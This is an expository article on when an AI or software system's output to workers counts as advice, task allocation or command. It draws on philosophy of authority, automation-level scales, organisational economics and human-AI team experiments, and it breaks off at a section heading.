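# Authority between people and AI systems in teams: when AI advises and when it commands

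## Advice, task allocation and command: what the words mean

Software now arranges a good deal of human work. It forecasts how many people a shop will need, draws up the rota, sends drivers to their next address and scores them afterwards. Using software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers is usually called algorithmic management. Pilots, nurses, judges and staff officers also work with systems that tell them, in some sense, what to do next. The same words on a screen can be something for a person to consider or something they must justify not following.

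A shop's scheduling program might produce the line "Ana works the till from nine". This could be a forecast, a suggestion, an assignment or an order, and one way to tell which is to ask what has gone wrong if Ana is in the stockroom at nine. If the line was a forecast, worked out from old rotas for somebody planning deliveries, then it was inaccurate and Ana did nothing wrong. If it was a suggestion to the shift manager, nothing has gone wrong, because the manager chose a different plan. If it was an assignment, the till is unstaffed and somebody has to cover it, though it may be nobody's fault. If it was an order, Ana is at fault unless she has an excuse.

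Advice is information or a suggestion that a person may weigh and set aside without having to answer for doing so. A command is an instruction that is meant to settle what its recipient will do, so that refusing needs an excuse. Task allocation is the decision about which person or machine does which piece of work, and it is not in itself advice or a command. A program can work out the best way to spread twelve people over five tills without commanding anybody. The result may then reach a worker as a proposal that she can swap with a colleague, or as a shift that the shop will discipline her for missing. Saying that a system only allocates tasks therefore doesn't settle whether it gives orders.

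### Experts and superiors

The philosophical distinction between theoretical and practical authority fits part of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), a theoretical authority is someone whose judgement gives other people a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does, while a practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. A good sales forecast for Saturday is something like a theoretical authority. The shift manager is a practical authority, so Ana has to work the till even if she thinks the manager is quite wrong about Saturday.

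Advice is harder to distinguish from command than it looks, because advice is also about action. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, gives the case of a patient whose doctor convinces him that he ought to go to hospital, but who stays at home out of fear. He believes her but hasn't taken her advice. People who do follow an expert often put their own contrary reasons aside, much as a subordinate does. They can even be to blame for not following, for instance if they promised an insurance company to do as the doctor tells them. On this account, an officer can create a duty by announcing it, but a doctor can't. To command someone is to put them under an obligation by communicating the intention to do so.

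Employers can do something very similar to the insurance example with software. Suppose a shop buys a program that makes suggestions, then tells its managers to follow them or explain in writing why not. The program's output hasn't changed, but the employer, who unlike the program has the authority to give orders, now requires managers to justify setting it aside. This rule turns the suggestions into instructions, even if they are still labelled as suggestions.

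The people involved can find it hard to tell when this has happened. Owens remarks that commands are rather rare outside the military, since superiors prefer to ask, or to explain why the job needs doing, and to keep their authority in reserve. Employers, teachers and hosts often leave it unclear whether they are asking or ordering. A "suggested shift" can be just as unclear, and refusing one may be the only way for a worker to find out how optional it is.

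### What a command does to a decision

Most later writers start from Joseph Raz's account or argue with it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in "subjecting one's will to that of another". In Raz's analysis, a command does two things. First, it gives the subordinate a content-independent reason. Ana has a reason to be on the till because the manager told her to, and she would have had the same kind of reason to be in the stockroom if the manager had said that. Second, it gives her a reason not to act on certain other reasons, which Raz calls an exclusionary reason. Together, the two make a pre-emptive reason, which replaces a person's own weighing of the case instead of being added to it.

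A person can have a reason not to act on other reasons even when no boss is involved. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, retells Raz's example of an investor who has until midnight to accept a complicated deal. She is exhausted and upset, and she turns the deal down because she can't trust herself that evening to judge whether it is bad.

Suppose Ana's reasons to work in the stockroom have a weight of 5, her reasons to work on the till have a weight of 3, and her manager tells her to work on the till. If the instruction is simply one more reason, with a weight of 4, the till wins by 7 to 5. But if a late delivery then raises the stockroom's weight to 8, Ana should leave the till. On Raz's view she should stay, because reasons about where she would be more useful were the manager's to weigh and no longer count, however heavy they get. She may still think about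 them, as long as she doesn't act on them.

The exclusion has limits. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager's directive displaces an employee's view that some other activity would be more efficient, but the manager may have no authority over the employee's view that the task is dangerous or immoral. Raz's test for whether people should obey someone who claims authority is the normal justification thesis. They should obey if they would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the directives than by working things out alone.

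Many philosophers doubt that authority excludes any reasons. Himma lists Emran Mian and Stephen Perry among those who hold that Raz's special reasons are ordinary ones that happen to outweigh the rest, and himself argues that exclusionary reasons do nothing that weighing couldn't do. *Against Deference to Authority* (Quigley, 2023) raises a different objection, which is more useful here. Raz allows that authority varies from person to person, so that a pharmacologist needn't defer to the law about which drugs are safe. But rules are coarse, and even someone with no expertise can come across a fact that the rule-makers didn't consider. Quigley imagines a pandemic travel ban and a person whose sick relative lives a few streets away, just over a district boundary. To decide whether the ban binds in this case, the person has to weigh the very considerations that a binding rule is meant to exclude.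 Quigley would replace exclusion with a trained habit of obeying automatically unless certain warning signs prompt the person to stop and think.

In *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, Adams answers the critics by recasting the idea in terms of what reasons can justify, and gives up Raz's claim about which reasons may motivate. The dispute is still open, but it seems less pressing in a shop than in a state, because when a lorry arrives that the rota didn't allow for, Ana can usually go and ask. Quigley's problem still applies in full where there is nobody to ask, or nobody who can change the instruction.

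The habit view also shows, as Raz's doesn't, that people can form a habit of complying with advice as easily as with orders. Someone who has accepted a thousand sound suggestions may accept the next one without reading it. The tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any, is called automation bias. People may therefore come close to obeying a system even though no one has claimed a right to their obedience, so the authority claimed for an output and people's response to it need to be examined separately.

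There remains the matter of who answers for the result. Stephen Darwall argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that Raz is right about pre-emptive reasons, but that they exist because real authority brings accountability for compliance with it. That is the "refusing needs an excuse" part of the definition. Owens adds a movement in the other direction. When an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car, the order may come as a relief to a soldier who was hesitating, because the car's owner should now take the complaint to the officer. Had the officer only asked, the soldier would have had to answer for the decision too. (The soldier is still answerable for checking that the order is valid, and for how gently the confiscation goes, and no order excuses an atrocity.)

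Advice, by contrast, leaves responsibility for the decision with the person who takes it. The label matters because a firm that calls its system advisory but makes refusal impractical keeps control of the decision and leaves the blame with the employee. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long known a version of this problem as the responsibility–authority double bind, in which the machine runs the function and the person answers for the outcome.

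### How engineers divide the work

Engineers, by contrast, asked which jobs to give to the machine. The classic answer is a list from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Inagaki (2003) reproduces it in *Adaptive Automation*. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once. Several of the human advantages on the list are now outdated, most obviously long-term storage, though Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what later machines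 would do.

A designer can allocate tasks by comparing the abilities of people and machines, by automating whatever is possible and leaving people the rest, or by automating whatever is cheaper to automate. Inagaki objects that all three methods fix the division permanently, even though operators tire and conditions change, and that the last two may leave an operator unsure who is responsible for a function. A designer can also follow any of the three without considering whether the operator can hand a job back.

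The best-known scale of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how operators control unmanned undersea vehicles. The middle column below follows the simplified version in Inagaki's chapter, and the right-hand column shows what each level would mean in Ana's shop.

| Level | What the computer does | The shop's rota |
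| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nothing | The manager writes it by hand |
| 2 | Offers every option | The program lists all workable rotas |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows three |
| 4 | Suggests one | It shows one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It publishes when the manager clicks "approve" |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It publishes at six o'clock unless the manager stops it |
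| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It publishes and emails the manager |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It publishes, and the manager can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | It publishes, and emails only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts alone, without regard to the person | It publishes, and the manager has no part |

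The levels rank how much of the manager's work the program does. The "person" at every level is the manager, who operates the program, so the scale leaves Ana out. A rota's level therefore doesn't determine whether she has to follow it. A handwritten rota at level 1 can be an order that she would lose her job for ignoring, while one at level 10 can be a posting that staff rearrange among themselves. This gap makes sense because the scale comes from undersea work, where orders ran from the person to the machine. An operator at a console would program a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt, and could stop it with a button, so the scale didn't need to cover what the arm might require of the operator.

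Even for the operator, the level doesn't settle how binding an output is. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which can tell the pilots to climb, and they should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki puts this at level 4, "suggests one", because the system doesn't move the aircraft and pilots may disregard the advice when they are definitely sure it is wrong. But five seconds gives them little time to become that sure. Procedures can leave a person with little to do except carry out the instructions of a system classified as only making suggestions. Conversely, some people routinely overrule highly automated equipment.

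Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, improved on the single ladder by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A shop might have software collect sales figures and predict queues but leave the choice of rota to the manager. This model is more precise, and it shows influence that the ladder misses. For example, if an engine catches fire during take-off, some airliners delay the fire bell until the aircraft has reached a height such as 400 feet. The pilots still make every decision, but the system affects what they know when they make it. However, the four stages, like the ten levels, describe who does what, not whether anyone has to do as the machine indicates.

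*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* deals with systems that transfer tasks between a person and a computer during the work. It distinguishes the kind of automation from the authority to trigger a transfer. The operator or the computer can hold that authority, or they can share it through suggestions and approvals. Earlier experiments had found that the kind of automation and who holds the authority independently affect performance, workload and the operator's grasp of the situation. Inagaki thinks that only models and experiments can settle who should have the authority. They can show which arrangement works better, but the employer decides whether an operator who declines a transfer has to explain that to a supervisor.

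### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents tend to use fewer terms. A human is in the loop when a person must approve a system's output, or can stop it, before it takes effect, which covers levels 5 and 6. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Level 7 comes closest to this if the person can stop or undo the action, though the scale doesn't include that condition. From level 8 upwards, people are out of the loop or nearly so. Usage varies, and many writers put the level-6 veto on the loop because the output goes ahead by default unless the person acts to stop it, which makes a practical difference. Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" for an operator who is nominally in charge but has lost track of what the machine is doing.

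Like the scale, the vocabulary doesn't specify which person is involved in a decision. The rota has a "human in the loop" when the manager clicks "approve", even though Ana isn't the one approving it.

Titles and sign-offs can also overstate a manager's part in a decision. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, sorts arrangements by who frames the problem, who can redirect the work and who answers for the outcome, and calls them "Minotaur" when AI drives the decision with people still in the loop. One example is a hospital where a triage system sets the default order of patients and clinicians have limited power to change it. Jadad worries that an organisation can slide into this position without noticing, because people keep the titles and sign-offs while their oversight becomes ceremonial. The paper is a conceptual framework and has no data on how often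 that happens, but it explains why a signature is weak evidence of who decided.

### Four questions

Four questions about any system and any person who receives its output cover most of what the scales and the loop leave out. May the person decline to follow the output? What are the consequences of declining? Can the person check the output in the time available? Who can change or withdraw the system's role?

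Whether someone may decline a system's output depends partly on the relationship in which they receive it. Owens contrasts a cab driver with a chauffeur. A passenger can agree every turn of the route with a cab driver in advance, but once the journey has begun, only a chauffeur has to take new instructions. If the program can move Ana from the till to the stockroom at eleven and back at noon, she is in the chauffeur's position.

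People's silence is poor evidence that they had a right to refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, if it is clear how and when to give or withhold consent, and if dissent isn't prohibitively burdensome. Silence can meet these conditions when the chair of a board meeting asks for objections, but it may not when a rota goes up on Thursday night.

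A person who declines may face no consequences, have to fill in a box, or lose their job. In an argument about states, David Hume described a man whom others have carried aboard a ship and who can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into a stormy sea. Hume thought that the man's staying aboard shows no consent. A reasonable reply is that people do bind themselves when the alternative is terrible, as soldiers do when they surrender on terms. So severe consequences for declining don't prove that Ana never agreed to anything, but they do make her turning up at nine weak evidence that she weighed the rota and found it sensible. Low rates of override (setting a system's output aside and doing something else) are ambiguous in the same way, since they may mean that the outputs are good or that people who override them suffer for it.

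A formal right to refuse is of little use without the time and information to check. A manager can look over a rota for twelve people and see that someone is on the till during their holiday, but with a rota for four hundred and only ten minutes to check it, the manager could only guess whether it was right.

The last question is who can set or change the arrangement, and the person at the controls may have no say in it. Inagaki describes pilots who have set up an automatic landing on one runway when a controller, because of the wind, sends them to another that lacks the equipment for it. They have to switch off the autopilot and fly the approach by hand, over mountains and short of time. Neither the pilots nor the computer chose that change. In Ana's shop, the manager might be able to switch the program off for a week, or only head office might. If only head office can, the recognised right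 to decide (formal authority) and effective control over what is decided (real authority) may belong to different people. Somebody gave the program its job, whether or not a machine could hold authority of its own.

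## What organisational theory says about assigning work

Writers on management and economics were arguing about whether assigning work is a form of command long before software assigned any. Some treat an allocation as a plan, which people follow because it lets them work together, so a program that draws up rotas could coordinate a shop without giving anybody orders. Others hold that authority in a firm consists of telling employees what to work on, so a rota for employees is an order unless the employer has done something to make it less than one.

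### Plans that people follow without orders

Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben open the shop on a Sunday, and one of them has to work the till while the other unpacks stock. Each values a morning alone in the stockroom at 10, a morning alone on the till at 6, and a morning in the same place as the other at 0. The rota puts Ana on the till. She would prefer the stockroom, but Ben is already going there, so joining him would get her 0 instead of 6. She would therefore go to the till even if nobody checked.

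Ana and Ben had two workable plans and only needed to know which one they were both following. Economists call this a coordination problem, and it is the best reason to think that allocating work differs in kind from giving commands.

But the rota alone gives Ana no reason to stay if she would rather go home at noon than work the till, whatever Ben does. People can also disagree about which plan will work. *Employee or Contractor?* (Raith, 2023), a theoretical paper on why firms employ people, describes two earlier models in which coordination problems lead to one person becoming the boss. In Van den Steen's model, two people need authority to get them onto the same project because they hold different beliefs about what will succeed. In Rantakari's, one of two equals becomes the superior by finding out more.

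Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management, thought that firms could make most orders work like the Sunday rota. In her lecture to business people, *The Giving of Orders* (Follett, 1926), she observed that a head of sales doesn't give orders to a head of production. Each studies the market, and they do what the market requires. She wanted foremen and workers to deal with each other in the same way, so that "both should agree to take their orders from the situation". She called what they would find the law of the situation. If her cook or her stenographer pointed out something that reversed her instruction, she would accept it. An order then becomes a symbol of something people have already agreed, like a referee's "Go".

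The important part of Follett's proposal was that the worker should study the problem with the immediate superior, or with an expert, before anyone gave an order. "After the order has been given the subordinate must obey", she wrote, and she rejected the election of supervisors by workers. Scheduling software fits another part of her thinking, because it makes orders less personal. She complained of foremen whose manner caused strikes, and she praised scientific management, the movement that tried to find the best way of doing each job by studying it, for making orders less personal. But she also disliked orders from far away. People had told her that artillerymen suffered more mentally in the war than other soldiers because their targets reached them as numbers over the telephone. A rota that head office calculates from figures Ana never sees is more like those telephoned numbers than like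 joint study.

Follett also admits that people will often see the situation differently, and says only that they will then have a method for dealing with it. If Ana and her manager study the Saturday figures and still disagree about whether the queue or the delivery matters more, one of them has to give way, and it will usually be Ana. With software, part of the "situation" may also be somebody's policy. If head office has set the program to keep wages below a tenth of sales, the shortage of people on Saturday is a result of that limit.

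### Assigning tasks as the ordinary use of authority

Max Weber, the German sociologist who gave the classic account of bureaucracy, treated dividing up work and giving orders as parts of one arrangement. In *Economy and Society*, each office has fixed duties and the authority to give the commands those duties require. Weber's officials obey impersonal rules rather than a master's whims, so in a sense he had depersonalised orders before Follett did, though he still counted them as orders.

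Chester Barnard, a telephone company executive, added in 1938 that authority depends on the people who receive the orders. In a passage quoted by Raith, he wrote that people accept a communication as authoritative only if they believe it is compatible with their personal interest as a whole. They don't stop to consider this for most everyday instructions. Herbert Simon developed the idea into what is now usually called the zone of acceptance, the range of instructions that a member of an organisation will follow without judging each on its merits. Ana would move from the till to the stockroom without deliberating, but she would deliberate if the manager asked her to wash his car.

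Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951) makes the zone part of a mathematical model. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) gives Simon's definition of authority, under which a worker accepts a boss's authority by letting the boss select what the worker does, generally from a limited set of actions. Simon compares employment with a sales contract, in which the two sides fix the task and the price in advance. In an employment contract they fix only the wage, and the employer picks the task from the accepted set once it is clear what needs doing.

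Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt's *Use and Abuse of Authority* (2012) reports an experiment based on Simon's model, with numbers that are convenient for an example. The tasks were abstract, but they fit Ana's shop if it has ordinary days and delivery days, both equally likely, and if, when she signs, nobody knows which kind is coming.

| | Till | Unloading | Both at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost to Ana in effort | 0 | 40 | 130 |
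| Value to the shop, ordinary day | 160 | 80 | 190 |
| Value to the shop, delivery day | 30 | 200 | 230 |

If Ana and the shop fix her task in advance, their best choice is unloading, which is worth 140 to the shop on average and costs Ana 40, leaving 100 for them to share. If the shop can choose each morning, it can put her on the till on ordinary days and on unloading on delivery days. The average value is then 180 and the average cost 20, which leaves 160. With a wage of 100, each side gains 80.

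But once the wage is fixed, the shop does better by making Ana do both jobs at once every day. Its average value rises from 180 to 210, while Ana goes from 80 ahead to 30 behind. Their combined gain falls to 80, which is less than they would have had without flexibility. If the contract rules out doing both jobs at once, even a completely selfish shop will choose the till on ordinary days and unloading on delivery days, because those are its most profitable remaining options. Simon works out in his paper when it is rational to prefer an employment contract, and what limits it is rational to put on the employer's authority.

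Bartling and colleagues tested this in a laboratory game played for money. When employers and workers couldn't recognise each other from one round to the next, employers demanded the exhausting task in about half of the employment contracts, although they had announced in 98.2 per cent of employment offers that they wouldn't. Workers grew wary, and the share of employment contracts settled at about 40 per cent. When people kept the same identification numbers, so that a worker could refuse to deal again with an employer who had exploited them, abuse was much rarer and more than 80 per cent of contracts were for employment. Refusing an employer was probably easier in the laboratory than it is for someone with rent to pay, so the experiment may overstate this protection.

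In Simon's terms, a program that sends Ana to the till or the delivery bay each morning is exercising the employer's authority in its most typical form, even if the choice is sensible and calmly communicated. The law can also state this authority explicitly. Bartling and colleagues cite a provision of German law that lets employers determine the content, place and time of work, within the limits of fairness, contracts, collective agreements and statute.

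### Is an employer any different from a customer?

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz rejected this view in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They argued that an employer has no power over an employee that a customer doesn't have over a grocer. The customer can tell the grocer to sell her a particular brand of tuna, shop elsewhere if he won't, and sue if he sells her bad food. An employer can likewise tell an employee to type a letter instead of filing a document, but has no recourse beyond firing or suing. They saw an order as an offer in a bargain that the two sides continually renegotiate, which the employee accepts by doing the task.

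If this is right, nothing that happens in a firm is command, including task allocation. Raith accepts part of the argument. In his model, as in theirs, workers can't sign away the right to choose their own actions, and the employer can punish disobedience only by dismissal. But an employee who disobeys, unlike a contractor who turns down a job, breaks an agreement and may lose everything the job was going to bring. Employers therefore have to make the job worth keeping, which they do in the model by paying an "obedience wage premium" on top of the worker's expected cost of doing the work.

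Suppose Ana's job is worth £30 a week more to her than the next best one she could find, and she would otherwise keep it for a year. Refusing an instruction puts about £1,560 at risk, whereas a grocer who won't sell a particular tin of tuna risks the profit on one customer's shopping. But if another shop would hire Ana tomorrow at the same pay, Alchian and Demsetz describe her position rather well. The extent to which an assignment is an order would then depend on the local job market, and there is some evidence for such a connection. Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik (2006) found in a national survey of organisations that workers' autonomy was related to the costs of separation, as their theory of authority predicted.

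Courts have also repeatedly found substantial differences between labour contracts and sales contracts, according to Baudry and Tinel. Bartling and colleagues note that a grocer, unlike an employee, runs no risk that the customer will switch him to a more exhausting task after he has agreed the price.

In Raith's model, employment differs from contracting even when there is only one task to assign, because the employee has promised to be available. So a program that always puts Ana on the till may still be giving her orders about when to come in. The model also covers cases where many people could do the same job, such as driving for Uber, and the firm does better to offer a low price and wait for someone to accept. On paper this is allocation by offer, but whether it works that way in practice depends on what happens to drivers who keep declining.

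### Who decides when the boss knows less

Aghion and Tirole examine when the person with the right to give orders (formal authority) is not the person who actually decides (real authority). They draw on Weber's observation that officials who own none of an organisation's equipment can control much of what it does because they know more than their superiors.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate have several possible projects, which all look the same until someone investigates. Some would be disastrous, so neither will choose one at random. With probability *E*, the superior learns what every project is worth, and with probability *e*, the subordinate does. If the superior knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes the one he likes best, and she approves it because, on average, it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither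 knows, nothing happens. The subordinate's real authority, the chance that she approves his choice without knowing the projects' worth herself, is therefore (1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose the subordinate is a program that finds an answer 90 per cent of the time (*e* = 0.9) and the superior is a human reviewer. If the reviewer has time to investigate properly in only one case in ten (*E* = 0.1), the program's real authority is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The reviewer settles 10 per cent of cases on her own knowledge, and the remaining 9 per cent are left unresolved. If she can investigate six cases in ten (*E* = 0.6), the program's real authority falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, even though her job title, her right to refuse and the "approve" button are the same.

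In the model, the reviewer approves what she hasn't checked because that is her best option given how little she knows, not because she is lazy. She also has less reason to check as the program improves. Aghion and Tirole derive the superior's effort from the condition (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*), where *E* is the chance that she learns the answer herself and *e* is the chance that the subordinate finds one. The left-hand side is what she gains from becoming slightly more likely to know the answer, and the right-hand side is the extra effort this takes. *B* is the value to her of her own favourite project, and α is the fraction of that value she gets from the subordinate's favourite. If *B* = 1, α = 0.9 and *g*(*E*) = *E*²/2, then *E* = 1 − 0.9*e*. When the program finds an answer half the time, she checks 55 per cent of cases and the program has a real authority of about 0.23. When it finds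 an answer 90 per cent of the time, she checks 19 per cent and its real authority rises to about 0.73, without anyone changing a rule or delegating anything.

A human subordinate would also respond to the reviewer, by putting less effort into proposals he expected her to overrule. With a similar cost of effort, and a private benefit of 1 from getting his way, a subordinate facing *E* = 0.6 would cut his own *e* from 0.9 to 0.4, and his real authority would be 0.16 instead of 0.36. Because of this discouragement, the best-run firms in Aghion and Tirole's model always overload their managers. A manager with too much to do can't interfere, so subordinates can count on their work mattering. Software doesn't need that encouragement, though the people who maintain it might. A firm that gives a reviewer more recommendations than she can read therefore loses control without gaining the extra effort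 that makes the loss worthwhile in the model.

Overload and urgency are among the things that move real authority downwards. A superior with little time will investigate briefly and then approve. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and members of thesis juries, who usually have to accept the finished document if they waited for it before getting involved. In the slides *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans applied a similar idea to machines. He considers an overseer whose judgement gets worse as the number of environments to watch grows, until human oversight gives way to "real machine authority".

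The problem remains when the program acts first and a manager checks afterwards, an arrangement Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The superior can stop a project after it has started, but because stopping it is disruptive, she does so only when the mistake would do more harm than the disruption. If withdrawing a published rota would cause a manager 20 units of harm in phone calls and bad feeling, she will leave in place any error that would cause less than 20.

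A superior who can't check everything can still rule out some bad proposals. In one version of the model, some of the projects that look acceptable to the subordinate would lose the superior money, and she can refuse to approve a proposal until he shows that it isn't one of them. A reviewer could similarly reject any rota that arrives without proof that nobody is working during their holiday. This would rule out a bad rota, though she would know little more about which one is best.

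The formula assumes that an informed superior can overrule without consequences for herself, but a real reviewer may have to explain every override to her own boss. In that case even a high *E* won't give her much control. The formula also concentrates on who approves a proposal, though influence often comes earlier. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a framework for joint research by people and AI systems, observes that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives others see can shape a decision without any right to approve it. It considers human approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate. It also separates who performs an activity from who may authorise decisions about it. But reassigning an activity is itself a decision that requires authority, so allocation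 still depends on authority even in a scheme that separates them.

### When a better system makes people try less

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the same model to a firm that must give the final decision to either a human employee or an AI system. *E* is now the chance that the AI finds the firm's best option, and *e* is now the chance that the employee learns what the options are worth, which depends on how hard the employee tries.

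If the AI has the final decision, the employee's findings matter only when the AI has none. A better AI therefore gives the employee less reason to look for information, and the employee may, in the paper's phrase, "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the employee the final decision provides more reason to look, because the employee's findings then always count. But a good AI still weakens the incentive, because the employee can rely on it after finding nothing.

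The effect can be large enough that a better AI leaves the firm worse off. The table below shows results from the model's equations with the simplest cost of effort. It assumes that the firm's best option is worth 100 to the firm, that the employee's favourite is worth 90 to the firm, and that the employee values the AI's choice half as much as that favourite.

| AI finds the answer | Employee finds it, if the AI decides | Value to the firm | Employee finds it, if the employee decides | Value to the firm |
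| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 40% | 60% | 72 | 80% | 80 |
| 70% | 30% | 78 | 65% | 83 |
| 90% | 10% | 91 | 55% | 90 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 50% | 95 |

With these numbers, an AI that finds the answer 40 per cent of the time costs the firm 18 if the AI decides and 10 if the employee decides. If the AI finds the answer less than about 89 per cent of the time, the firm is better off with no AI than with letting it decide. An AI that always finds the answer should decide by itself.

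Athey and colleagues describe four types of AI. A "replacement" AI is good enough to be given authority to decide, and it keeps improving until people are no longer needed. An "augmentation" AI supports employees who keep that authority and whose effort hardly drops as the AI improves. An "unreliable" AI has authority to decide, but the firm deliberately keeps it worse than it could be so that people stay alert. An "antagonistic" AI leaves the decision to the employee and is biased towards options the employee dislikes, which gives the employee a reason to find a better one.

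A hospital is unlikely to buy an antagonistic AI, and the paper has no data on how real employees respond. Its employees look for answers only because they want the option they prefer, whereas a nurse who would be ashamed to miss something has another reason to look. The table also starts from 100 per cent effort, which is a generous assumption about people. But the basic mechanism requires only that people try less hard when their effort is less likely to matter. If they do, leaving an employee with the final decision won't by itself keep the AI in an advisory role, because the employee may stop forming the independent judgement that an adviser is supposed to inform.

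### Advisers who have no right to command

Organisations have long had people whose job is to advise, not to command. Line managers run the main work, such as production or sales, and give orders to the people who do it. Staff departments, such as accounting, human resources and legal affairs, give line managers specialist advice. The terms "line" and "staff" come from the military, where general staffs are the best-known example of a staff.

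In practice, the power of staff ranges from none to a good deal. Management textbooks describe four arrangements, and a program in Ana's shop could have any of them. In the first, the manager is free to ignore its sales forecast. In the second, she has to look at the forecast before she writes the rota but can still disregard it. In the third, she needs the program's agreement, for instance if it blocks any rota that breaks the rules on rest breaks. In the fourth, the program has the last word on one subject, such as overtime, for everyone in the shop. The forecast is advice in the first two arrangements, as long as she doesn't have to answer for disregarding it. In the other two she needs someone's permission to depart from the output, so "support system" is a misleading name.

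Even staff in purely advisory jobs can gain influence, because they have expertise, control information that line managers need, and are often closer to top management. In *Conflicts Between Staff and Line Managerial Officers* (1950), a study of industrial plants, the sociologist Melville Dalton attributed the resulting friction to staff officers' conspicuous ambition, their need to justify their existence, and their dependence on line managers. Advisers who have to show results have a motive to turn recommendations into requirements, but they also need line managers to cooperate, which limits how far they can go.

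Dalton's account may apply to the people who run a rota program, though not directly to the program, which has no ambitions. Analysts at head office have careers to make and a budget to defend, and a high rate of compliance with their rotas is an obvious thing to show the board. Staff officers once had to persuade a foreman to use a new schedule, and the foreman could quietly let it fail. That limit is weaker if the program sends shifts straight to workers' phones, because the analysts no longer need the shift manager's help.

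### Machines, agreed plans and live assignments

Whether assigning work counts as command depends on who receives the work. When the program sends a cleaning robot to aisle four, it gives nobody an order, because a robot can't owe anyone an explanation for not complying. Somebody is still exercising authority, but over a thing. Aghion and Tirole, following Grossman, Hart and Moore, note that owning an asset gives the owner the right to decide how to use it. This authority affects people through the work left for them. If the program gives a packing machine all the light orders, Ana gets the heavy ones, and she may or may not have a say in that.

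Suppose instead that the staff meet on Monday and agree to let the program assign the Saturday shifts, with everyone taking the early start in turn. The program then gives Ana the early start on Saturday. Its role is close to that of Follett's referee, because it only applies a rule Ana helped to make. If she doesn't turn up, she owes her colleagues an explanation because she broke a promise to them. The staff can change the scheme together next Monday.

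Ana also agreed to her employment contract, as Simon could point out, but in that contract she agreed to let someone else choose her tasks, whereas on Monday she agreed to a particular way of choosing them. If the program starts to give early shifts to whoever sold most the week before, it has gone beyond what the staff agreed, and they are entitled to say so. An employer who changes how they choose between the till and the stockroom is usually still within the contract. A plan that people once agreed to can also come to work like the contract, with someone else choosing their tasks, if they lose the power to revise it.

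Now suppose the program moves Ana between the till, the stockroom and the delivery bay every 15 minutes, records each refusal, and gives fewer hours to people who refuse. She can't check whether a move makes sense before the next one arrives, and only head office can change the settings. Weber, Barnard and Simon would recognise this as authority. Alchian and Demsetz could still call each move an offer, but refusing one reduces Ana's hours the next month, while a grocer risks no comparable loss by refusing to sell one customer a tin of tuna.

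The speed of the changes doesn't make these moves commands. A food bank could use the same program to move its volunteers around just as often. They would mostly go where it sent them, because the food bank needs people at the door and people filling boxes. But a volunteer who would rather keep filling boxes could say so, swap with the person next to her, and come back the following week.

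## Experiments in which a machine assigns or judges people's work

Ana and the food bank's volunteers might carry the same boxes to the same places, and someone timing them couldn't tell who was under orders. Experimenters have a similar problem. They can measure how fast a team works when a machine assigns the tasks, and ask people whether they liked it. But people who are happy to have a machine assign their work may not be willing to let it judge that work or penalise them for refusing a task.

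Most experiments don't let the machine assign or judge people's work. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams, all from before April 2025, and sorted them by what each team member did. They defined managing as directing, supervising or overseeing others in an authoritative role, and advising as giving expert support without authority over the person advised. The AI advised in 32 studies and managed in 2, while people managed in 20 and advised in 4. In 18 studies, the person accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation and made the final decision.

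There is much evidence about whether people take a machine's advice, but very little about whether they take its orders. Those numbers probably understate the gap. None of the 54 teams had a manager from outside the team, and none had members who contributed separately without interacting. Delivery drivers who each carry their own parcels, under a program that head office controls, work under both arrangements. The typical experiment had one person and one AI, often playing a game.

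Only one of the review's two authors sorted the papers, and they searched only for papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. That search would miss research on "human-robot" teams, including an unusually direct test of machine allocation.

### A robot that hands out the tasks

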